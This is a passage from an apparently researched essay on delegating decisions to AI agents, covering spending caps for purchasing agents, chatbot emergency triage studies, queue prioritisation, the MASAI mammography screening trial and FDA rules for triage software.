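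On a $50,000 contract, 1.5% is $750, which would not pay for much of a human negotiator's time. This makes small contracts a sensible place to use an agent, and bounds on each term limit how bad a deal can be. However, people who worked at Walmart co-wrote the article, and there appears to be no independent evaluation. Walmart has also apparently not published the amounts above which a person must approve a deal.

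Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them). A negotiating agent that may offer only a 2% discount but never has to consult anyone has little authority and great autonomy. In their simulated supply chain, more autonomy helped companies near the factory and harmed those near the customer. The overall link between autonomy and cost was weak, so a company can't assume that more supervision will save it money.

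### What a cap is worth

In economics, the delegation problem is deciding which decisions a principal should allow an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström posed this problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). Melumad and Shibano solved a simple version in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991). Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* (2008) worked out more generally when a cap is the best rule.

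Suppose the right spend on an order is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $10,000. The agent knows the right amount but always wants to spend b more. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Without a cap, the loss on every order is b². With a cap c, the expected loss is

(c − b)b² + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3

The first term covers orders on which the agent stays below the cap, and the second covers orders on which it reaches the cap. The sum is smallest when (1 − c)² = b², so the best cap is 1 − b as long as b is below one half. The expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3.

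If b is 0.1, the agent overspends by $1,000 and the best cap is $9,000. The agent reaches this cap whenever the right amount is between $8,000 and $10,000, so the cap equals the average right amount for those orders. In the last column of the table, the agent also mistakes boxes for single items on one order in 1,000 and tries to spend $100,000.

| Rule | Expected loss from steady overspending | Expected loss with the rare error added |
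|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.0100 | 0.1003 |
| Best cap ($9,000) | 0.0087 | 0.0089 |
| Loose cap ($20,000) | 0.0100 | 0.0123 |
| Fixed amount ($5,000) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The best cap reduces the loss from steady overspending by only 13%. It leaves 80% of orders unchanged, and it makes the agent spend too little when the right amount is above $9,000. A fixed amount is much worse because it doesn't use what the agent knows. A fixed amount would be better than no cap only if the agent overspent by more than about $2,900.

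A cap is much more useful against rare, large errors, which the standard model leaves out. With the rare error included, the best cap reduces the expected loss by 91%, and even the $20,000 cap, which never affects an ordinary order, reduces it by 88%. A company therefore gains more from making sure some cap is enforced than from calculating its exact level.

The model also accounts only for the amount spent. A cap applies equally to useful stock and to useless purchases such as the Stockholm café's canned tomatoes. American Express faces the same problem with its planned protection against agents' mistakes. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026) reports that the company may reject claims where the customer's request was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". A customer who wants protection would have to name a product or a measurable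 feature, which makes using an agent less convenient.

### Who is bound by the contract

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so if its purchase creates a contract, the contract is between the seller and the principal. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

An employer can be bound by a purchase that exceeds an employee's spending limit if the seller had no reason to know about the limit and the employer's own conduct made the employee appear authorised. Courts may treat software similarly, though there are few decisions about AI agents. A signed mandate would help the agent's principal, because a seller who received a mandate for one pair of shoes could hardly claim to have believed that the agent was allowed to order 100.

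An absurd price doesn't necessarily invalidate a contract either. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the deals, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. It based this on what the programmer of the profiting program knew when writing it, and found that the programmer had not known the other side would be trading by mistake. That approach would be harder to apply to a language model, whose developer doesn't write out its decisions in advance.

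For ordinary shopping, the seller's returns policy will often matter more than contract law. AI Central's *The Alexa Exception* reports that Walmart's policy also covers purchases in which an agent failed to act as the customer intended. A company whose agent orders custom-made parts usually cannot return them, so it has more reason to require a person's approval before the order goes out.

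## Judging how urgently a patient needs care

A spending cap limits how much a bad purchase can cost, but nothing similar limits the harm when an agent misjudges how long a patient can wait. In emergency departments, nurses usually make this judgement, called triage, when a patient arrives. Many use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (needs little more than an examination). According to *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, triage takes account of both how ill patients are and how much care they will probably need. Chatbots now make a similar judgement for people at home who are deciding whether to go to an emergency department, see a doctor or wait.

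Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, under-triage can delay treatment of a life-threatening illness, while over-triage takes staff away from sicker patients and adds to crowding, which tends to go with worse outcomes. So over-triage can also harm patients, though usually not the patient who was over-triaged.

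### When to send someone to emergency care

The rule for choosing between acting and doing nothing applies here too. The harm from acting wrongly is the cost of a needless visit, C_over, and the gain from acting rightly is the avoided cost of a missed emergency, C_under. An agent should therefore send a person in when the probability p of an emergency is high enough that

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

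If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for sending someone in is a 1/51 chance of an emergency, or about 2%. Of 50 people right at that threshold, about 49 will not have an emergency. A triage system that follows the rule will therefore send in many people who didn't need to go, and a system that almost never does this is probably missing emergencies.

Medical knowledge alone doesn't determine the ratio of 50. If a missed emergency is only ten times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold rises to 9%. How bad a needless visit is depends on how full the department is and what the patient has to pay. A health service or its clinicians should choose the ratio, because an agent that isn't given one will still apply one implicitly.

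### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section for health questions within its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Researchers from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs.

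The researchers then varied four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This gave 16 combinations for each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to decide the right level of urgency. Half of the descriptions had one right answer, and Ramaswamy and colleagues report these results for them:

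| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The errors on non-urgent cases were fairly mild. ChatGPT Health mostly told these patients to book an appointment and sent none of them to an emergency department. Measurements reduced over-triage for these cases from 95.3% of responses to 34.4%.

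The 51.6% for emergencies comes from only two diagnoses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a later test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery), all 128 of its responses were correct. Combining the two tests gives an under-triage rate of 17%, but neither figure is a general rate for emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

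In one version of the asthma scenario, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief, and had low oxygen. ChatGPT Health said the attack did not seem immediately life-threatening because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That reasoning addresses whether the patient is already clearly in danger, but at a threshold of 2%, the patient should go in even if the attack will probably pass. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble with cases that involved an "element of time".

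The chatbot's stated confidence would not have helped a clinician find its mistakes. Confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and among responses to the same case it did not predict which were right. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a nurse would therefore have selected cases almost at random.

Reassurance from family or friends also affected the advice. In cases with two acceptable answers, the chatbot departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of responses with reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. Only 21 of the 40 changed responses were less urgent than usual, so this is better evidence that the advice was unstable than that reassurance consistently pushed it towards waiting.

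### The crisis banner

ChatGPT can display a banner with the number of a US suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT on seven scenarios in which the patient had suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, the patient had thought about a method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained no test results, but in none of 16 when it included normal lab results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

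The researchers also concluded that the banner appeared more often for patients who had not identified a method than for those who had. The evidence for this is weaker, because 23 of the 25 banners shown to patients without a method came from one scenario. A missing banner doesn't mean the written advice was bad. In the two psychiatric scenarios with a single right answer, the chatbot rated the urgency too low in only 1 of 64 responses.

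Still, the threshold for showing the banner should be close to zero, because an unnecessary one takes only a few seconds to read. If failing to show it to someone at risk is 10,000 times as harmful as showing it unnecessarily, it should appear whenever the probability of risk exceeds 0.01%. All 224 responses would easily have met that threshold. Software outside the model could show the banner whenever a message mentions suicide, and the model could detect less direct wording.

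### How much of the result comes from the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. Medical Economics reports the company's argument that the product is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

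One of the journal's referees also pointed out that the 16 variations barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses amounted to much less testing than it might seem.

For Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, the main question was how far the format affected the result. They gave the same 60 descriptions, without the variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. These are the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

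| Description | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | One letter | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |

The free-text answers look worse partly because they were hard to score. All those counted as under-triage were scored as "within 24–48 hours", but the models had typically advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. In an earlier experiment with a different description of asthma, free text had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers and in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter.

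The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often current chatbots miss emergencies. But OpenAI's objection doesn't remove the problem. Advice such as "go in if your ketones are high" leaves the decision to the patient, and it works only if the patient has a test and uses it. Most responses in every format also rated the asthma case without measurements too low. A doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that this patient needed an emergency department, so even doctors disagree about when a patient needs emergency care.

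ChatGPT has changed since the January test, which used a version of GPT-5 mini, according to the study's log. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received in May, is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, but doesn't give a rate of triage errors. By July, when OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider US release, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. If one in 1,000 of them had an emergency, each percentage point of under-triage among those emergencies would affect 3,000 people a week.

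### Naming the illness and judging the urgency

A study of patients at a Boston hospital seems to give a much better picture of AI in emergency care. Two doctors and o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, read the records of 76 emergency patients and listed possible diagnoses. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports that, with only the information available at triage, o1 named the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for the doctors. That is 51 patients for o1, and 42 and 38 for the doctors.

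The study did not test triage, though. In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident, points out that the two doctors were specialists in internal medicine. All 76 patients were also ill enough to be admitted, so the sample left out everyone a triage nurse could safely have told to wait. Panthagani adds that an emergency doctor first tries to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them, and only then looks for the exact diagnosis.

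Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 95% chance of heartburn and a 5% chance of a heart attack. Heartburn is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient should go to the emergency department because a 5% chance of a heart attack is above the 2% threshold. A model that diagnosed every such patient with heartburn and sent them home would be right 95% of the time but miss every heart attack.

ChatGPT Health made the opposite mistake with ketoacidosis. In some responses it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers regard even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency.

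A preprint of the Boston study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), includes a test closer to triage. It measured how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses appeared on each list in a set of teaching cases. An earlier version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than doctors did. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often centre more on triage and immediate treatment than on diagnostic accuracy.

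Larger studies have compared models' urgency ratings with those of hospital staff. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. It measured how well the models' ratings agreed with the nurses' on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a method that took the model through the decision step by step came close to the agreement usually found between people.

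The models did worse at choosing between the emergency department and an urgent care practice, a decision that resembles the threshold problem. Their agreement with the actual choice was 0.30 at best. In a test of repeatability, answers varied substantially in 23% of cases, so a patient's rating could depend on which run the hospital used.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* found similar limits in 39,375 Greek cases. The two best of seven models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the doctors' urgency level in 61.7% of cases. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

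A model that disagrees with a nurse or doctor may be right, since trained staff also misjudge a sizeable minority of patients. Records alone can't show whether patients would have done better with the model's rating. Benning et al. and Brodeur et al. both call for prospective studies, which follow patients while staff use the system. Such a study should measure how quickly seriously ill patients receive treatment, how many die, and how much longer other patients wait.

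### Errors that differ by sex and race

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by race or gender. In cases where the patient needed a doctor within 48 hours and there was a single right answer, ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 19 of 112 responses about Black patients and 16 of 112 about white patients. The figures for women and men were also 19 and 16.

This is weak evidence that the chatbot treats the groups equally. The results for race are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from about half to seven and a half times the odds of under-triage. The researchers acknowledge this, and mention an earlier study by Omar and colleagues that found demographic bias in general-purpose models. If the observed gap of 2.7 percentage points were real, it would mean 27 more under-triaged patients per 1,000. A hospital would need nearly 3,000 urgent cases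 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small.

The test also changed only the words that described the patient. Women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have no chest pain, so replacing "man" with "woman" but keeping the same symptoms can't show whether a model misses such cases. It also can't show how a model handles patients who describe their symptoms in a second language. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, makes a similar criticism of the Boston study, which did not analyse whether o1's errors were concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms.

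Checking how often a model agrees with nurses can hide bias against a group of patients. If nurses underrate one group's pain, a model that copies them will score well for agreement and repeat the mistake. A hospital should therefore take the patients who turned out to be seriously ill and compare how often the model underrated their urgency in each group.

### Raising and lowering urgency

Under-triage is usually more harmful than over-triage, so a hospital could let an agent raise a patient's urgency by itself but require a clinician's agreement to lower it. If a nurse missed a warning sign, the agent could raise the patient's rating within seconds, but it could not make a sick patient wait longer by mistakenly lowering their rating on its own.

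It could still do so by raising other patients' ratings. Consider one doctor who sees patients for an average of 12 minutes, is busy 80% of the time and always takes urgent patients first. The nurse rates 25% of patients as urgent, and the agent then adds more. If arrivals are random and consultation times follow an exponential distribution, a standard queueing formula gives these average waits:

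| Patients rated urgent | Wait if urgent | Wait if not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (nurse alone) | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 35% | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 50% | 16 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 75% | 24 minutes | 120 minutes |

If the agent raises the urgent share to 50%, a seriously ill patient whom the nurse had missed waits 16 minutes instead of 60, but each patient whom the nurse had correctly rated as urgent waits four minutes longer. If a minute's delay is equally harmful to all of these patients, the agent has to find at least one missed patient for every 11 correctly rated as urgent to offset the added delay. At 35% it needs only one for every 35, but at 75% it needs one for every three. Patients whom both the nurse and the agent miss are worse off at all three shares.

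The proposal is therefore sensible if the agent raises few patients and chooses them well. A hospital could let it raise urgency freely until the urgent group reaches, say, 35% of patients. After that, a nurse would review each further upgrade the agent proposes. The limit should never block upgrades outright, because the next patient could be having a heart attack. Nurses also need to be able to reverse needless upgrades quickly, or the upgrades will accumulate through the day.

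Requiring agreement to lower a rating adds little work in a hospital where a nurse already sees every patient. How much it helps depends on whether the nurse judges independently. Brodeur and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors using GPT-4 scored 41% on treatment decisions, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone and 34% for doctors without it. Xing suggests that the doctors using GPT-4 may have been deferring to it, although the similar scores don't prove this. A hospital can reduce the risk of deference by having the nurse rate the patient before seeing the agent's suggestion.

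### Staying at home and the order of the queue

Telling someone to stay at home is the riskiest of these decisions for a chatbot to make alone, because there may be nobody there to notice the patient getting worse, as staff might in a waiting room. Christine Bowles, an Australian emergency physician, also points out in The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases* that triage nurses use non-verbal communication, which a typed message doesn't provide.

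However, a clinician can't approve every such message. If 1% of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users needed a five-minute call, that would take 250,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of about 6,250 nurses. Most of those calls would be about colds and sore muscles.

A simpler limit is a fixed list of warning signs for each common complaint. Before the chatbot could advise someone with asthma to stay at home, software would check that the person had answered questions about breathlessness and how well the inhaler was working. If an answer was worrying or missing, the software would block the advice and direct the person to a nurse line or emergency care. The chatbot should also tell the person which changes mean they must seek help. These checks would send some people to seek care they didn't need, and would miss illnesses whose warning signs were not on the list.

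The order of patients within a level matters because most emergency patients fall into the middle levels, where small differences in priority can change waiting times a lot. An agent could rank these patients by the expected harm from each hour of delay, as Horvitz's Priorities system did for email. It can't have one-way authority within a level, because moving one patient up always moves another down.

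The hospital can instead see patients in order of arrival by default and let the agent move a patient forward only if nobody else's wait would then exceed a fixed maximum. Software can enforce that maximum without assessing anyone's symptoms. The hospital should also compare average waits by sex, race and language every month, because a patient who repeatedly loses a few places in the queue can't know it.

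## Deciding how closely a scan is read: mammography screening

In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial called MASAI, researchers let software decide whether one radiologist or two should examine a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. This is a much smaller decision than a chatbot makes when it tells a patient to stay at home, which may go unchecked. The trial compared this arrangement with ordinary screening in about 106,000 women.

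European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. This takes a lot of work, most of it spent on scans of women without cancer, who make up more than 99% of those screened. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

### How the score decides

The software, Transpara, is far simpler than an email or coding agent. It doesn't decide whether a woman has cancer. It gives each scan a score, and the hospital's image system applies a fixed rule to that score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the steps:

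1. Transpara analyses the scan and gives it a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of scans would get each score.
2. The image system puts scans with scores of 1 to 9 on a list for one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 on a list for two.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the scan. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist can then turn on marks that show suspicious areas.
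4. If the score is 10, another radiologist also reads the scan and can see what the first one concluded.
5. The radiologists clear the woman, recall her for more tests, or refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two radiologists.

The system also flagged the 1% of scans with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women with these scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If Transpara failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it, as in ordinary screening. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

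An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the score separated the scans:

| Score | Radiologists | Marks available | Scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |
| None | Two | No | 306 | 0 |

Suppose a second radiologist finds one more cancer for every ten that the first finds, whatever the scan's score. Among scans with a score of 10, the second radiologist would find about 19 of the 208 cancers, or one per 150 readings. Among scans with lower scores, the second radiologist would find three or four more, or one per 10,000 readings. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, each extra cancer would take three hours of work to find among scans with a score of 10 and 200 hours among the rest.

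### What the trial found

The image system assigned women at random to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The reported rates work out to 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 with ordinary reading.

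| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Workload fell by 44%, as it had in the interim analysis. At 50 readings an hour, that saved about 970 hours. False alarms were almost equally common in both groups.

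The 80.5% is hard to interpret because the AI-supported group had 420 cancers in total and the other group 355, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Some of the 65 additional cancers may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers that AI-supported screening found early and that the other group's doctors will find at a later screening. But some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those also raises the percentage while exposing women to treatment they don't need.

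The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Each group had only three cases of the lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that often stays harmless. AI-supported screening found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with 16 compared with 6. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because finding cancers early should mean fewer advanced cancers later.

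The trial also can't show which part of the system found the additional cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which two radiologists found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one, so sending most scans to a single radiologist should by itself have slightly reduced detection. The gain therefore probably came from the marks and the visible scores. A hospital that adopted only the routing would save the same work but might find fewer cancers than before.

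### What a non-inferiority result means

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers. These are a good measure of missed cases, and they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Before the trial, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload.

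The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is below the 20% limit, the researchers could conclude that AI-supported screening was non-inferior. They could not conclude that it reduced interval cancers, because the range includes no change and a moderate increase. The result also does not show that the two methods are equally good.

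With a 15% margin, the same data would not have shown non-inferiority. In absolute terms, however, the uncertainty is small. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women, and a 35% decrease would mean about six fewer.

Choosing 20% was a judgement about values as well as statistics. In a group of 53,000 women, it meant accepting the possibility of about 19 more interval cancers to save roughly 970 hours of radiologists' time. People rather than software have to decide whether that is a fair exchange, and a health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably choose a stricter limit.

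### Moving a scan up the queue

Other software changes only the order in which scans are read, not the number of readers. This delays other patients, as in an emergency department, although it seems even safer than changing the number of readers. MASAI's routing mostly avoids this delay.

Suppose five scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. If they are read in order of arrival, the results are ready after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. If the software moves the last scan to the front, that patient's result comes 40 minutes sooner and the other four each come ten minutes later, so the total waiting time is the same. The change is worthwhile if a minute's delay harms the fifth patient more than it harms the other four on average.

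The software may also be wrong. If it missed a collapsed lung in the third patient, that patient's result now takes 40 minutes instead of 30. If three more scans arrive and the software moves each of them ahead too, the result takes 70 minutes.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated this with data from a Hamburg hospital. Their software ranked chest X-rays by what it detected, with a collapsed lung as the most urgent finding, but it missed 18% of collapsed lungs. These are the times until a report was ready:

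| Reading order | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal scan, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes | 80 minutes |
| AI priority | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes | 114 minutes |
| AI priority with a maximum wait | 39 minutes | 979 minutes | 114 minutes |

Under the maximum-wait rule, any scan that had waited too long moved to the front of the queue. This removed most of the added risk for patients the software had missed, and added only three minutes to the average wait for a collapsed lung. Making the software more sensitive did not work as well. When Baltruschat and colleagues set it to miss only 5% of cases, it raised more false alarms, and the longest wait for a collapsed lung rose to 1,293 minutes.

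A faster report helps the patient only if somebody acts on it sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that tested this with 93,326 chest X-rays from five English hospital trusts. Radiologists could see the AI's findings every day, but the software moved suspicious scans forward in the queue only on randomly chosen days, so the trial isolated the effect of the reordering.

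| Median time from X-ray | With AI priority | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan, the usual next test | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Only the improvement in reporting time was statistically significant. Saving 13 hours makes little difference when diagnosis takes six weeks, and the hospitals had limited capacity to arrange the next tests faster. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, which explains the long median. But among scans done within two weeks, the median was eight days in both groups.

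In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use AI to decide which of these X-rays to read first unless they also change what happens next. The result doesn't rule out a benefit for strokes, where treatment can start within the hour and minutes matter.

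### Do radiologists follow wrong suggestions?

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A wrong grade doesn't always mean a missed cancer, but the experiment suggests that long experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions.

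MASAI's radiologists were much more willing to disagree with software than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of a coding agent's dangerous commands. Transpara flagged 655 scans as extremely high risk, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. The radiologists were doing their usual work and saw cancers regularly, which probably made them more willing to disagree.

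A radiologist who sees a score of 2 may also look less carefully, and nobody else will read that scan. Lång and colleagues hoped that the score would influence how radiologists read. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. The results on false alarms and interval cancers suggest that showing radiologists the score did no great harm during the trial. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely too heavily on the software as they gain confidence in it.

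Radiologists can also ignore software that is right. In 53 of LungIMPACT's 558 lung cancer cases, the AI called the X-ray abnormal but the radiology report called it normal. The median time to diagnosis was 106 days for these patients, compared with 38 when both called the X-ray abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few clear errors in the reports, and the AI may sometimes have flagged something other than the cancer.

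Following the AI every time would not have been a good solution, because when experts reviewed X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, they rejected about two of the AI's positive findings for every one they accepted. A radiologist who has dismissed many false alarms may also dismiss a real one, a problem similar to approval fatigue in people who supervise coding agents.

### What triage software may do in the US

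The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a legal category for this kind of software in 2018, after the company Viz.ai applied to sell ContaCT, which alerts specialists to suspected strokes. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a product in this category analyses images and notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent one is waiting. It may not:

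- mark or highlight a location in the original image
- remove a case from the reading queue
- replace the standard of care, which remains the default for every patient

For one type of product in the category, the FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software gives no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification, so a clinician who receives an alert still has to find the problem in the image. Transpara as used in MASAI would not fit this category, because it marks suspicious areas. Its saving in workload also would not carry over to most US screening, where a single radiologist already reads each mammogram.

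The FDA lists delay to other patients as a risk of these products. It relies on testing and labelling to control that risk and doesn't require a maximum wait. Manufacturers must show that their product provides effective triage, and the regulation's example is faster review of the prioritised images. In LungIMPACT, the software sped up review but not diagnosis, so a product could do well on that measure without helping patients.

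Each new product in this category normally needs FDA review before sale. A petition in October 2025 asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, and AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists triage software among them. The FDA refused in April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, it cited differences in performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products after sale.

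### Why researchers could test this decision

Transpara's routing decision had only two possible results, so the researchers could compare it directly with giving every scan two readers. An agent that clears an inbox or runs a shop makes hundreds of different choices, and a good or bad month doesn't show which ones caused it.

A radiologist still read every scan, which limited the harm if the scores turned out to be poor. This probably also made the trial easier to accept, and only 172 of 106,106 women opted out. The researchers also had a stopping rule that allowed them to halt the trial if AI-supported screening found as few as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The interim analysis found 6.1 per 1,000.

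Missed cancers also come to light eventually. When a doctor diagnoses one, it enters a cancer registry, and researchers can link it to the earlier scan. Email triage has no similar registry of job applicants whose messages a filter has hidden. Even with a registry, the interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 would be hard to interpret without the comparison group's rate of 1.76, because it could reflect either good screening or a healthy population.

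The trial's results may not hold at other hospitals, because all the readings took place at one centre, with one brand of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so they can't compare results by either. AI-supported screening also found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference could be due to chance, but a hospital should watch for it.

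A much larger British trial has now begun. Nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years to test whether most scans need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. If the trial divided women evenly and found the same rates as MASAI, the range for interval cancers would narrow to between about 22% and 1% fewer, which would be just enough to show a reduction.

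By the time the British results arrive, many hospitals will be using newer software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7, the version in MASAI, with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get two readers even if the hospital keeps the same rule. The MASAI team is keeping its mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them. These tests will show how the scores change, but not how radiologists respond to them.

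## Which decisions laws and published frameworks reserve for people

The MASAI trial researchers chose to keep a radiologist on every scan. In other cases, a law requires a person's involvement or a published framework recommends it. The general principles in these laws and frameworks sound alike, so it is better to compare what each requires or recommends when an agent deletes 200 emails, adds a software package that nobody on the project knows, places a $9,000 order, or lowers a patient's urgency rating.

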